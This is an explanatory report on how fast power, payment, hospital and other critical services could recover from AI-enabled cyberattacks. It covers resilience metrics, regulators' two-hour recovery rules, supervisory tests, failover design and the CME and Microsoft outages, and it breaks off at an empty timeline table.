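# How quickly critical infrastructure could recover from AI-enabled disruption

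## What quick recovery means and who expects it

Critical infrastructure means the services whose loss quickly harms a society: power, water, payments, hospitals, communications and transport. An AI-enabled disruption is an interruption of one of these services by an attack that artificial intelligence (AI) systems planned, carried out, sped up or multiplied. Regulators, bankers, insurance specialists and security researchers disagree about how soon a service would work again after such an attack, and few of them give an estimate in hours or days.

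An AI-enabled attack could disrupt infrastructure in familiar ways. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, described AI as "scaling existing weaknesses" in insecure software, brittle systems and automation that people trust too much. If she is right, outages from before the AI era are fair evidence of how long a single victim needs to recover, but much weaker evidence of how many victims there would be.

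### Resumption, full recovery and endurance

"Working again" can mean either resumption or full recovery, which may be weeks apart. Resumption is when a service starts working again for its users, perhaps only in part, and the restoration time is the time from failure to resumption. Full recovery comes later, when staff have cleared the backlog, the records agree and normal capacity is back. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights kept running late because road and rail delays stopped airline employees from getting to work.

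Endurance time is how long users can cope on stocks, backup power or manual work before serious harm begins. Charles Marino, a former adviser to the US Department of Homeland Security, recommended that Americans keep one to two weeks of household supplies in case energy and water fail, which would in effect lengthen their endurance time (EconoTimes, *Former Homeland Security Adviser Urges U.S. AI Cyber Preparedness*, 2026).

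Serious harm begins when the restoration time exceeds the endurance time. Suppose a hospital has generator fuel for 48 hours. It could get through a 40-hour blackout with some expense and lost sleep, but a 60-hour blackout would leave patients on ventilators without power for the last 12 hours unless someone delivered more fuel. So a repair that is quick enough for one service can be far too slow for another.

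### Measuring lost service

Restoration time alone misses how deep an outage went. The standard remedy comes from earthquake research. Bruneau, Chang and colleagues (2003), in *A framework to quantitatively assess and enhance the seismic resilience of communities*, proposed adding up the shortfall in service over the whole period of the disruption. If Q(t) is the share of normal service that users receive at time t, the loss is

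$$L = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \left[1 - Q(t)\right] dt$$

where t₀ is the moment of failure and t₁ the moment of full recovery. The result is in service-hours, meaning hours of complete service lost. An earthquake typically knocks Q down at a stroke and repair crews then raise it gradually, so on a graph the lost area looks like a triangle. Engineers call it the resilience triangle, and other researchers have cited the 2003 paper nearly 4,000 times.

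A service that is completely out for 10 hours and then returns all at once loses 10 × 1 = 10 service-hours. If engineers restored it evenly over those 10 hours, the loss would form a triangle on a graph and total only 5 service-hours. A service that runs at half capacity for 14 days (336 hours) never stops, but it loses 336 × 0.5 = 168 service-hours, nearly 17 times as much as the 10-hour outage.

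Service-hours measure the size of a loss, but they must be compared with endurance time to show whether people could bear it. Losing half the normal water supply for fourteen days and losing all of it for seven both amount to 168 service-hours. A town can ration water during the first outage, but a town with only two days of stored water would run out during the second. The formula also leaves out the number of users, so the result has to be multiplied by that number.

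### The case for a quick recovery

In April 2026 the US AI company Anthropic was withholding its newest model, Claude Mythos, from the public because of the model's skill at hacking. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which British financial authorities and firms sit with the National Cyber Security Centre, met to discuss it. The group's co-chairs, the Bank of England and the industry body UK Finance, then declared the industry "prepared for these developments and emerging cyber risks more broadly". William James's Reuters report on the statement, *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group*, gives no recovery time. A bank that is well prepared to keep intruders out can still be slow to restart after one gets in.

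In May the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial conduct, wrote that firms "should be able to respond to and recover from disruption quickly". This is a demand on firms, not a forecast of how quickly they will recover. In the same statement, the three institutions judged that current AI models already exceed what a skilled human practitioner could achieve in cyber operations.

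Only people who doubt cyber catastrophe altogether actually argue that recovery would be quick. Tom Johansmeyer, who once led the unit at the data firm Verisk that estimates insured losses from disasters, makes the case in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (2024). He bases it on what he calls reversibility, the ease of undoing the damage. After a storm, crews have to repair thousands of broken objects in thousands of places. A cyberattack mostly leaves the objects intact, so engineers can undo its effects from far fewer places.

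He mainly compares two blackouts. In 2015 a cyberattack on Ukraine's grid cut power to 230,000 people for up to six hours. In 2021 Hurricane Ida destroyed over 22,000 poles, 26,000 spans of wire and 5,261 transformers, leaving 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week. That is at most 1.4 million person-hours without power for the attack and at least 185 million for the storm.

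Johansmeyer finds the same gap in financial losses. He counted 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, each of which affected many companies and cost at least $800 million in 2023 dollars. Together they cost $310.4 billion, compared with about $4.3 trillion for natural disasters from 1998 to 2021. *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (Johansmeyer, 2025) added four events from 2023 and 2024, including the attack on the US medical-payments firm Change Healthcare and the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. The four cost $8–10 billion in total, while natural disasters cost $318 billion in 2024 alone. *Small and Unthreatening* (Johansmeyer, 2026) again describes the damage from the best-known malware outbreaks as limited and reversible.

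Financial losses are poor evidence of recovery time. A service can be down for weeks with modest measured losses if its users find a substitute, or if insurers don't count the losses of the people affected. The comparison between the Ukraine attack and Hurricane Ida is better evidence because it uses hours, but the attack was small and the storm was very large. It supports the view that attacks are reversible when they leave equipment working, but it doesn't show what would happen after an attack that burned out transformers.

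Small Wars Journal also cites the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, hit the company in May 2021, and fuel was moving again in five days. Five days was the time to resumption, but whether that was quick depends on how much fuel the filling stations along the route had in their tanks.

Ciaran Martin's *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* (2025) relies less on fast repair. Martin, who used to head the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that societies have mostly avoided making human safety depend solely on computers, so a system failure delays people but doesn't hurt them. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, airlines cancelled a huge number of flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. He makes an exception for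 healthcare, where a network failure can disrupt the scheduling of life-saving operations.

Martin also gives a reason not to take too much comfort from the short outages on record. Only a few states have had the skill for the most damaging operations, and those states weigh the consequences before using it. James Lewis, on whose work Johansmeyer builds, similarly argues in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* that attackers will not risk massive American retaliation. If that is why catastrophes have not happened, the outages were short partly because attackers held back, and they are weaker evidence of how fast engineers can work. Martin thinks the small number of capable attackers is the part of the old balance that AI is weakening most, because terrorist groups that have long wanted such tools may now get them.

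### The case for longer disruption

Sam Woods heads the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks. In May 2026, weeks after the Bank co-signed a statement using the word "prepared", he warned that the newest AI models could well bring "quite significant disruption" to the financial sector. According to Phoebe Seers (2026), in *Britain's bank regulator expects 'quite significant disruption' from latest AI models*, part of his reasoning was that AI finds flaws faster, so banks must install fixes faster, and he called that patching "the main driver of outages" in the system. In June he put AI-driven cyber risk "top of the list" of unsettled threats, according to FStech's *UK regulator warns AI cyber risks pose top banking threat*.

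Woods did not say that recovery would be slow, and his remark is compatible with the April statement if the coming year brings many outages and each one is short. Chris Matthews reported for Newsweek, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, that Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, expects attacks and outages to be the "new norm" for years. Her forecast is likewise about how often services will fail and leaves open how long each failure will last.

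Andrew Faulhaber of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a more pessimistic scenario, set in 2030, in *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* (July 2026). Power fails across the United States, people cannot withdraw money or buy food and fuel, flights stop, phone lines go dead, and hospitals run down their limited backup power with patients on ventilators. Restoration time exceeds endurance time in several services at once. Faulhaber does not say how long restoration would take or how the attackers would cause the failures. His more useful contribution is a proposal that the responding agencies have a physical operations centre, because the attack would degrade the digital channels they would otherwise use to organise the repair.

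POWER's *minutes to exploit months to recover* says AI can discover and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an incident. Those months include the time before anyone notices the intruder, when the service may be running normally, so they do not measure how long it takes to restore service.

The most clearly specified estimate falls between those of the two camps. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a grid attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times the Ukrainian blackout of 2015, which is consistent with GovAI's own estimate that such an attack would be four orders of magnitude larger than any grid cyberattack on record. No single technical step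 makes such an attack infeasible, but attackers are limited by their capacity to coordinate different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. Much of the dispute is over whether AI agents will supply that capacity. GovAI regards a $10 billion attack as qualitatively easier.

### Can existing resilience measures settle it?

Several groups have tried to measure how well a society would withstand harm from AI, but their scores don't show how quickly its infrastructure would recover. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) group indicators by a country's vulnerability, its capacity to cope immediately after a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. For cyber risks, their indicators of coping capacity include incident response arrangements, how fast organisations install patches, and the supply of security professionals, which they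 suggest estimating from a country's users of the coding site GitHub. None of these measures how long a service such as the payment system would take to restart. In a trial on Australia, the researchers found no cybersecurity index with usable detail, and without an agreed baseline they could not tell whether the country's results were good enough.

Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. On the lost-service graph, absorption makes the drop shallower and recovery makes it shorter. In a cyberattack, absorption can mean isolating infected parts of a network while backup systems carry the critical work, and recovery can mean rebuilding from offline copies. They find little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-related risks. The US government's scale for cyber incidents grades the harm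 an incident threatens, not how long it lasts.

### Making the expectation testable

The claim that infrastructure would recover quickly is too broad to check unless one specifies the service, the kind of failure, the number of victims and whether the attacker is still inside the affected systems.

How quickly a service is expected to recover depends on how long people can cope without it. Regulators want the most important payment and clearing systems running again within two hours, while many households could manage for days without a bank branch. A train is in a safe state once it halts after a signal failure, but a hospital has no equivalent.

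Disruption is easiest to reverse when a fault has stopped the software but left the data intact. It is harder to reverse when an attacker has wiped or quietly altered the data, because engineers then have to establish what the correct records were. The experts Axios interviewed worried that several smaller attacks could add up to data wipes on an unprecedented scale. When equipment is broken, the repair starts to resemble the one after Ida.

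The number of victims matters because when one bank fails, its customers can use another and its engineers can call in outside help. If fifty banks fail at once, customers have no alternative and the banks all need the same specialists. The International Monetary Fund warns of such "correlated failures" in a passage that appears in Business Today's *UK regulator flags risks from powerful AI models disruptioning finance sector* (2026). Almost every short restoration time that the sceptics cite involves only one company or region.

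After an accident, such as the 2023 failure of Britain's air traffic control system, engineers face no opponent and can restart as soon as the system works. After an attack, they should first confirm that the intruder is out and that the data are correct, a standard known as safe resumption. An intruder who remains may undo the repair. In one of the two routes to a $100 billion blackout that GovAI examined, the attackers would have to sustain the blackout while operators tried to end it. Given the same damage, the restoration time after an accident is therefore best read as a minimum for an attack.

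## Recovery deadlines set by regulators and what tests of them found

Few critical services have a legal recovery deadline in hours, and most of those that do are in finance. Elsewhere, the law usually requires a plan and lets the operator decide the timing. Most of the financial deadlines govern what an organisation prepares beforehand, so a long outage does not automatically break the law.

### What a continuity rule requires

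Continuity rules require organisations to prepare for interruptions. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, wrote one of the strictest for US clearing houses whose failure could destabilise the financial system. CustomsMobile's *System safeguards for systemically important derivatives clearing organizations* reproduces the text as of February 2026.

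Each of these clearing houses must have a plan that aims to restart processing, clearing and settlement "no later than two hours following the disruption", whatever the cause. It must have enough equipment and staff to carry out the plan, which means a second site outside its home region, on different power, water, transport and telecoms, and enough people living and working outside that region to run it. It must also regularly test whether it can meet the two-hour target.

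If such a clearing house took five hours to restart after a flood, the delay alone would not, on a plain reading, break the rule, which requires a plan that aims for recovery within two hours and enough resources to achieve it. The delay would be good evidence that the resources fell short, though, and the CFTC could act on that. Congress gave the CFTC the same powers over these clearing houses that a federal banking regulator has over an insured bank, including the power to impose fines, issue cease-and-desist orders and remove managers (Federal Register, 2013).

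### Where the two hours came from

The two-hour figure goes back to the planning that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2002 the US Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, circulated a draft on how the financial sector should recover from a disaster that disabled a whole metropolitan area. They received about 90 comment letters. Commenters generally accepted two hours as achievable for the organisations at the core of clearing and settlement, though "somewhat aggressive" for some of them because of the volume and complexity of their data.

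The Federal Reserve, OCC and SEC published the final version, the *Interagency Paper on Sound Practices*, in April 2003. It asked the core organisations to be able to recover within the same business day, with an "overall goal" of two hours. Firms that handle at least 5% of the value of a critical market were to strive for four hours, since they cannot finish their own transactions until the core organisations are working again. The paper did not cover trading or retail banking, so it set no target for reopening a stock exchange or restoring cash machines.

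The regulators warned against reading these times as "hard and fast deadlines". Actual recovery times would depend on the time of day, the extent of the damage and above all whether the telephone and data lines still worked. Unlike most later rules, the regulators used "recovery" to mean finishing transactions already under way and "resumption" to mean accepting new ones.

The regulators were planning for a physical disaster, so they wanted back-up sites far enough away to escape whatever destroyed the main one. This in effect assumes that a clean copy of the data survives at the other site. An attacker can defeat that assumption without destroying anything, either by reaching both sites over the network or by making false entries that the main site copies to the back-up.

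The goal became an international standard in April 2012, when the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published their Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures. Principle 17 calls for a plan, including a second site, that lets critical computer systems restart within two hours of a disruption. The plan should also let the infrastructure complete settlement by the end of the same day, "even in case of extreme circumstances".

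When the CFTC proposed making two-hour recovery a legal requirement in the US, some clearing houses objected. CME, the Chicago futures exchange group, warned of "enormous costs" and wanted to keep the 2003 arrangement, under which same-day recovery was expected and two-hour recovery was voluntary. The Options Clearing Corporation wrote that it often took three hours to recover fully, and that pushing for a faster recovery would raise the risk of errors and backlogs. ICE Clear Credit, which clears credit derivatives, was less concerned because its systems had taken about two hours to recover in past disaster-recovery tests.

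The CFTC answered that a two-hour recovery target may have been an aspiration in 2003, but standards and technology had since advanced, and foreign clearing houses would face the same target. It adopted the rule in 2013. By then CME had found the budget and was working towards two hours. Ordinary US clearing houses, which the rule doesn't cover, have until the next business day to recover.

Before the rule took effect, well-funded clearing houses with standby sites reported recovery times of two to three hours. Those times make two hours a reasonable target when the standby site works, but they are weak evidence of how quickly a clearing house could recover from a cyberattack that corrupted the records at both sites.

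### The financial rules in 2026

In their draft *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), CPMI and IOSCO call the international principles "fit for purpose". They leave the two-hour recovery target unchanged, although they write that attackers using AI can now identify flaws and craft exploits in hours, while traditional security processes took days or weeks to detect and fix problems. The toolkit is voluntary advice, and the two bodies say it imposes no additional standards. They opened the draft for comment in September, with a deadline of December 1.

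The principles are not binding until national regulators write them into their own rules. International bank capital rules give regulators an incentive to do so, because a bank gets less favourable treatment for its dealings with a clearing house whose regulator has not adopted rules consistent with the principles. This makes such a clearing house more expensive for its members to use, which the CFTC gave as one of its reasons for acting.

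Guidance that CPMI and IOSCO issued in 2016, quoted in their *Implementation monitoring of the PFMI* (2022), applies the two-hour recovery target to cyberattacks. An infrastructure should be able to restart safely within two hours "even in the case of extreme but plausible scenarios", but it should use its judgement if restarting would spread the damage. It should also plan for missing the target, for example by processing the most important transactions by hand.

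The SEC's Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) covers US securities exchanges, clearing agencies and some other market operators. Its section *Obligations related to policies and procedures of SCI entities* (eCFR, the US government's online copy, current to August 2026) requires them to have plans "reasonably designed to achieve" the restart of critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption and the restart of trading by the next business day.

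Regulation SCI requires a market operator to review its recovery plan after a failure and promptly correct any deficiencies. The SEC can take enforcement action against an operator whose plan was unreasonable, but the regulation treats a plan that matches recognised industry standards as reasonable. Exchanges must also identify the smallest group of members needed for an orderly market and make them take part in scheduled tests, according to eCFR's *SCI entity business continuity and disaster recovery plans testing requirements*. An SEC proposal would have extended the regulation to more firms, but the agency withdrew it in June 2025 along with 13 others, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* and Proskauer's *SEC withdraws fourteen rule proposals*.

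The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (European Union, 2022), is a single law for banks, insurers, exchanges and other financial firms. It was still in force in August 2026, although the European Commission had proposed amendments in November 2025. Most firms choose their own recovery times under DORA, but the detailed standards in European Union (2024) require clearing houses to have a maximum recovery time for critical functions "that is not longer than 2 hours" and to make end-of-day payments on time in all circumstances.

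DORA also requires a clearing house's recovery plans to allow it to recover every transaction in progress when the disruption struck, according to Advisera's *Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods*, which reproduces the DORA article. This can be harder than restarting the computers. A clearing house that is running again after 90 minutes but has lost the last ten minutes of trades has met the time limit, yet it cannot tell its members exactly what they owe. National authorities enforce DORA and can impose penalties.

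Britain kept the EU's older clearing-house rule after Brexit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 153/2013* (2013), which was still UK law at the end of 2023, requires clearing houses to test their plans against a "two hour maximum recovery time objective".

British regulators instead require banks, insurers and other large financial firms to set their own limits on disruption. Under rules that the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA published in 2021, each firm names its important business services and sets an impact tolerance for each. The tolerance is the most disruption the service could suffer before causing intolerable harm to customers or endangering the firm or the financial system, and it must include a length of time. Firms had until March 31, 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

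An impact tolerance is close to a legal version of endurance time, because it is based on what users can bear rather than what engineers can do. Its weakness is that each firm sets its own. A bank that sets a tolerance of two days for a service and restores it in 40 hours has complied, while a bank that sets one day and takes 30 hours has not, even though its customers waited less. A firm that breaches its tolerance must explain the breach to its supervisor and fix the cause, and regulators can fine it under their general powers.

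### Rules outside finance

The nearest equivalent in electricity to the two-hour rule is Great Britain's Electricity System Restoration Standard. By the end of December 2026, the system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours of a total blackout, and all demand nationally within five days. These deadlines are far longer than any in finance, and the operator could meet them even if a blackout outlasted the 48 hours of generator fuel in the earlier hospital example.

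In the United States, reliability standards require grid operators to keep an approved restoration plan, train staff in it, and test the generators they would use for a black start (restarting a dead grid without outside power). The standards set no deadline for restoring power.

The security rule of the US health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to have plans for backing up data, restoring it and operating in an emergency, but sets no time limit for recovery. In January 2025 the health department proposed a 72-hour limit for restoring certain systems and data. Water utilities serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, write an emergency response plan and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency every five years that they have done so. These requirements set no deadline for restoring water service.

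In many of these rules, the deadlines given in hours are for notifying the authorities. US telephone companies have 120 minutes to notify the communications regulator after discovering a large outage. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors including energy, transport, health, water and digital networks, gives organisations 24 hours to send an early warning of a serious incident and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. NIS2 also requires backups, disaster recovery and crisis management, with maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important organisations, but it sets no deadline for restoring service.

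| Service | Legal time limit for restoring it | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Systemically important US clearing houses | 2 hours | CFTC |
| Other US clearing houses | Next business day | CFTC |
| Critical systems of US securities markets | 2 hours | Regulation SCI |
| Trading on US stock exchanges | Next business day | Regulation SCI |
| EU clearing houses | 2 hours | DORA standards |
| Important services of large UK financial firms | Each firm sets its own | Impact tolerances |
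| Electricity in Great Britain | 60% of regional demand in 24 hours, all demand in 5 days | Electricity System Restoration Standard |
| Electricity in the US | None, plan required | Reliability standards |
| US hospital records | None, plan required | HIPAA |
| US drinking water | None, plan required | Federal water law |
| US telephone networks | None, 120 minutes to report | Communications regulator |
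| EU energy, transport, health and water | None, plan required and 24 hours to warn | NIS2 |

The services with the shortest recovery deadlines are ones that most people seldom deal with directly. A clearing house has to recover quickly because every bank and broker that trades through it must wait, and because risk from unsettled trades builds up overnight. Hospital patients can wait much less time, yet the law sets no recovery deadline for a hospital's records system. Cost and the number of operators probably explain part of the difference. A regulator can closely supervise a handful of clearing houses, and their members can pay for a duplicate site, which would be a heavy expense for a small water utility.

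### What reviews of the plans found

CPMI and IOSCO have checked twice whether infrastructures were ready to meet the two-hour deadline. The earlier review, in July 2021, covered 38 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions and looked at continuity planning for all kinds of disruption. CPMI and IOSCO concluded that "some, and potentially many" did not seem to aim for a timely restart, according to Investment Executive's *Financial market plumbing not prepared for quick recovery, regs warn*.

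For the 2022 review, which dealt with cyberattacks, 37 infrastructures from 29 jurisdictions volunteered to answer 85 questions about their own arrangements as of February 2021. The reviewers did not ask for the policy documents. They discussed the early findings with the participants at a workshop that June.

A "significant majority" of infrastructures answered that they had plans to resume operations within two hours of an attack. A small number were still writing theirs, and some of these also had no fallback if they missed the target. CPMI-IOSCO classed this as the review's one "serious issue of concern". Another small number had plans but recognised that these would miss the target in the most extreme attacks. Workshop participants gave the example of ransomware that compromises data, where an infrastructure has to trade the accuracy of its records against the speed of its restart. CPMI-IOSCO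 published no exact counts for either group.

The majority's answers deserve some scepticism, because infrastructures that identified no attack that would keep them down for longer than two hours may have considered milder attacks than the others did. The survey could not show which scenarios each had used. An infrastructure that reported a gap may have been better prepared than one that reported none, because it had thought harder about what could go wrong.

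The answers about testing were worse: after a significant change to their systems, a significant majority of respondents did not test whether their backup data were intact, and most did not run penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. Most also left their critical suppliers and the other infrastructures they connect to out of their recovery tests. After an attack on its data, a clearing house would most need sound backups and working connections, so many of the two-hour plans relied on parts that nobody had recently checked.

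The reviewers saw only anonymised answers, because the originals could contain sensitive information, so they could not tell national supervisors which infrastructures had the gaps. The answers are also nearly six years old. Some plans have surely improved since then, but the attacks they must cope with have become easier to mount.

### The European Central Bank's stress test

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, came closer to a real test in 2024. It asked 109 banks to assume that every preventive measure had failed and that an attack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems. The exercise therefore assessed response and recovery rather than prevention.

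All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. The ECB also required 28 of them, chosen to cover different business models and countries, to actually recover their systems and provide evidence that the recovery had worked. Supervisors visited these 28 banks.

The ECB said in July 2024 that banks had response and recovery frameworks, but that "areas for improvement remain". It told them to plan for a wider range of attacks, to be able to meet their own recovery objectives and to properly assess how much they depended on outside technology suppliers. It gave each bank individual feedback and used the findings in its annual supervisory review. It did not publish how long the 28 recoveries took.

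The omitted figures would be among the most useful available on how long a large bank needs to rebuild a core database. The public result supports only the conclusion that big euro-area banks have thought about losing their core data and that many have more work to do. Outsiders can't tell from it whether a typical bank would need eight hours or eight days to recover. The ECB's advice that banks should be able to meet their own recovery objectives suggests that some could not.

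### What each kind of test can show

A legal recovery deadline shows how long a regulator thinks society can wait and how quickly an operator has committed to recover. Evidence that the operator can meet the deadline has to come from tests and real outages, and different tests measure different things.

In a tabletop exercise, managers talk through an imagined incident. They find out whether everyone knows who may order a shutdown, whom to call when email is down, and which customers come first. Not knowing these things causes delays, and the exercise is easy enough to repeat often. But no one restarts a computer, so if the plan assumes that restoring a database takes 40 minutes, the managers will assume the same, even if it actually takes six hours.

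A live failover test measures how long staff take to move a service from its main system to its standby, where they ideally run real transactions. ICE Clear Credit's two-hour figure came from disaster-recovery tests. In 2003, regulators wanted firms to test together with their counterparties and suppliers, to check that the connections worked and that the standby could take the full load. These tests are good evidence about recovery from a fire or a broken data centre, but weaker evidence about recovery from an attack, because the operator usually schedules the test in advance, the right specialists are on duty, and the data on the standby are sound.

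In red-team testing, hired specialists imitate a real intruder against an organisation's working systems, usually without warning most of its defenders. The tests can show whether an intruder would get in, how far they would get and how long it would take someone to notice, which has to happen before any repair. Red teams don't wreck the systems they reach, so the tests reveal little about how long rebuilding would take. In 2021, a few of the infrastructures in the CPMI-IOSCO review had no red-team tests in their programmes, though most of these planned to add them.

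The best way to estimate how long recovery from a destructive attack would take is to restore a system from its backups and time it, as 28 banks did for the ECB. But staff in a test know that no intruder will attack the restored system, and each bank has its own engineers and suppliers available to help. An AI-enabled attack on many banks in the same week would remove both advantages. Some of the sectors in the CPMI-IOSCO review had not held an industry-wide test in the previous three years.

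## Switching to a backup system

The two-hour deadlines for clearing houses assume that a standby system is ready to take over when the main one fails. Switching over can take seconds when every part of the process works, but a different part went wrong in each of four accidents between September 2025 and November 2026. In the three accidents with a known end, operators took between ten hours and about three months to restore service.

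### How a failover works

Before an operator can switch to a backup system, it must already have copied its data to a second site. One of the two ways to do this is synchronous copying, in which the main system waits after each change until the second site confirms that it has stored the change too. No confirmed change is lost if the main site fails, but the wait delays every change. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip to a site 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. Some trading firms pay to put their machines near an exchange's computers to save far less time than that.

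The further a backup site is from the main one, the harder it is to keep its copy of the data exact. Operators with distant backup sites therefore often copy asynchronously, which means that the main system carries on without waiting and the copy trails slightly behind. If a system handles 1,000 transactions a second and the copy is five seconds behind, a sudden failure loses 5,000 transactions, which staff must reconstruct from other records. In 2003 the regulators wanted backup sites far from the main one, which makes such losses harder to avoid.

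Backup sites come in three grades. A hot site has computers already running with nearly current data, and it can take over in seconds or minutes. A warm site has the equipment in place, but staff have to start the software and load the latest data, which usually takes hours. A cold site is little more than a building with power, cooling and network lines. Staff have to bring in computers and restore everything from backups, which may take days or weeks. A two-hour deadline more or less rules out a cold site, and a warm site will meet it only if the staff are quick and well practised.

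Even a hot site does not protect against bad data, because copying software cannot distinguish a legitimate change from a malicious one. If an intruder deletes a million records at the main site, the software deletes them at the second site a moment later, and faster copying leaves less time to stop it. To recover from bad data, an operator needs backup snapshots of the data, taken at particular moments and kept where someone on the network cannot alter them. If an intruder changes some records on Monday morning and staff notice on Thursday, the standby will also have been wrong since Monday. The last clean snapshot may be from Sunday night, and staff would then have to check or re-enter three days of work.

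The main system usually sends the standby a regular signal, known as a heartbeat, and the standby treats the main system as failed after several missed beats. If the threshold is too short, a brief interruption triggers an unnecessary switch, and if it is too long, the outage lasts longer. Missed heartbeats may also mean only that the connection between the sites has broken. If the standby then takes over while the main system is still working, both accept transactions and their records diverge, a problem engineers call split brain. Designers guard against this by giving a third site a deciding vote and by cutting off the old system before the new one starts. Machines that are slow or overheating are harder to detect because they may keep sending heartbeats.

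Software or a person must then decide to switch. Software normally decides for a single component, but it can fail to switch, as it did in 2020 when a storage device at the Tokyo Stock Exchange broke and its twin did not take over. Managers usually decide for a whole site, because switching is itself disruptive. They have to compare how long the switch would take with how long the repair would take, and they can only guess at the repair time. If switching takes two hours and they expect a repair within one, it is sensible to wait. If the engineers then ask for another hour, waiting looks sensible again. This can continue for many hours, with each decision to wait looking reasonable when it is made.

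Setting a time limit in advance keeps managers from waiting too long for a repair. If switching takes two hours, managers who wait two hours before switching will never have an outage more than twice as long as the best choice in hindsight. If the repair takes less than two hours, waiting was the right choice. If it takes longer, the outage lasts four hours, when an immediate switch would have taken two. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental rule, after a skier who rents until the fees add up to the price of a pair of skis and then buys. When there is a legal deadline, the waiting and the switching must both fit inside it, so an operator that needs 90 minutes to switch and has a two-hour deadline has 30 minutes to decide.

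After the decision to switch, engineers redirect users to the standby, which must have enough capacity for all of them. Customers' computers may keep using the old network address for minutes or hours, and customers with private lines also need a line to the second site. Before the standby accepts new business, staff should compare its last transactions with customers' own records and, if they are still readable, the main site's. Once the main site is repaired, engineers reverse the direction of copying, wait for the site to catch up, and switch back, preferably at a quiet time. Switching back carries the same risks as the first switch.

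### CME, November 2025

CME Group runs futures and options markets that handled an average of more than 26 million contracts a day in October 2025. Its computers sit in a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, where it has rented space since selling the building to CyrusOne, a data-centre company, in 2016. Its disaster plan calls for switching to a second data centre in the New York area.

According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), staff and contractors at Aurora did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system became overloaded and the building heated up, although the site never lost power. CME said the first attempts at repair "further exacerbated the problem" and that several chillers then failed.

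Bloomberg Law's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne first told its clients about technical problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time on November 27, Thanksgiving Day. At 8:41 p.m. Central, more than 16 hours later, CME told its own clients that its markets had halted. Bloomberg puts the interval at about 12 hours, perhaps because it counted to the cooling failure and not to the halt.

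CME did not use the New York site because it believed the outage would be short. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* that the exchange kept emailing clients that night that it would fix the problem in the "near term" while the temperature inside the data center went above 100°F (38°C). Trading in gold, oil and interest-rate futures stopped from Tokyo to London for a little more than 10 hours. CME Direct, one of the exchange's trading platforms, stayed offline for most of Friday, and CME had everything running by the end of that trading day. Even then, some market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at all times, held back until they were sure the problem was fixed.

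CME's delay was close to the sequence of reasonable-looking delays above, but CME also had to judge a repair that another company was carrying out in a building CME no longer owned, and the first attempts made things worse. Waiting was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Trading firms have spent years competing for positions around the Aurora site, and many would have had slower connections, or perhaps none, in New York. It was also a holiday night with little trading in the United States. But if the switch needed two hours and CME had given the repair two hours first, its markets would have reopened in about four hours instead of ten.

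The two-hour rule for clearing houses does not cover CME's trading platforms. A reviewer checking CME's documents would have found that it had a second site and a plan for using it. The weak point was the judgement about when to switch, which a document could have settled in advance only by setting a time limit that managers could not extend.

### Microsoft, November 2026

Microsoft 365 is Microsoft's online package of email, documents and meetings. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its email service, Exchange Online, failed on November 12, 2026, and that the disruption reached 74 countries. The fault was in the gateway, a large group of servers that users' connections pass through to reach Exchange and many other services.

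In its final report, dated November 20, Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a hidden Windows defect that made these servers freeze under heavy load and affected only the configuration Exchange used on them. Microsoft had introduced the defect in July as part of a fix. Its laboratory tests missed the defect because the test machines had fewer processor cores and carried different traffic, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The gateway then ran without trouble for more than three months.

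Servers providing nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity were then out of use, a routine automatic failover had moved traffic from the meeting service Teams onto the gateway, and North American offices were at their busiest. In its preliminary account, Microsoft blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated fault the day before, but in its final report it blamed planned maintenance. Microsoft considers all three conditions normal, even together, and believes the gateway would have handled them without the defect.

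| Time (UTC) | Since the failure began | Event |
|---|---|---|
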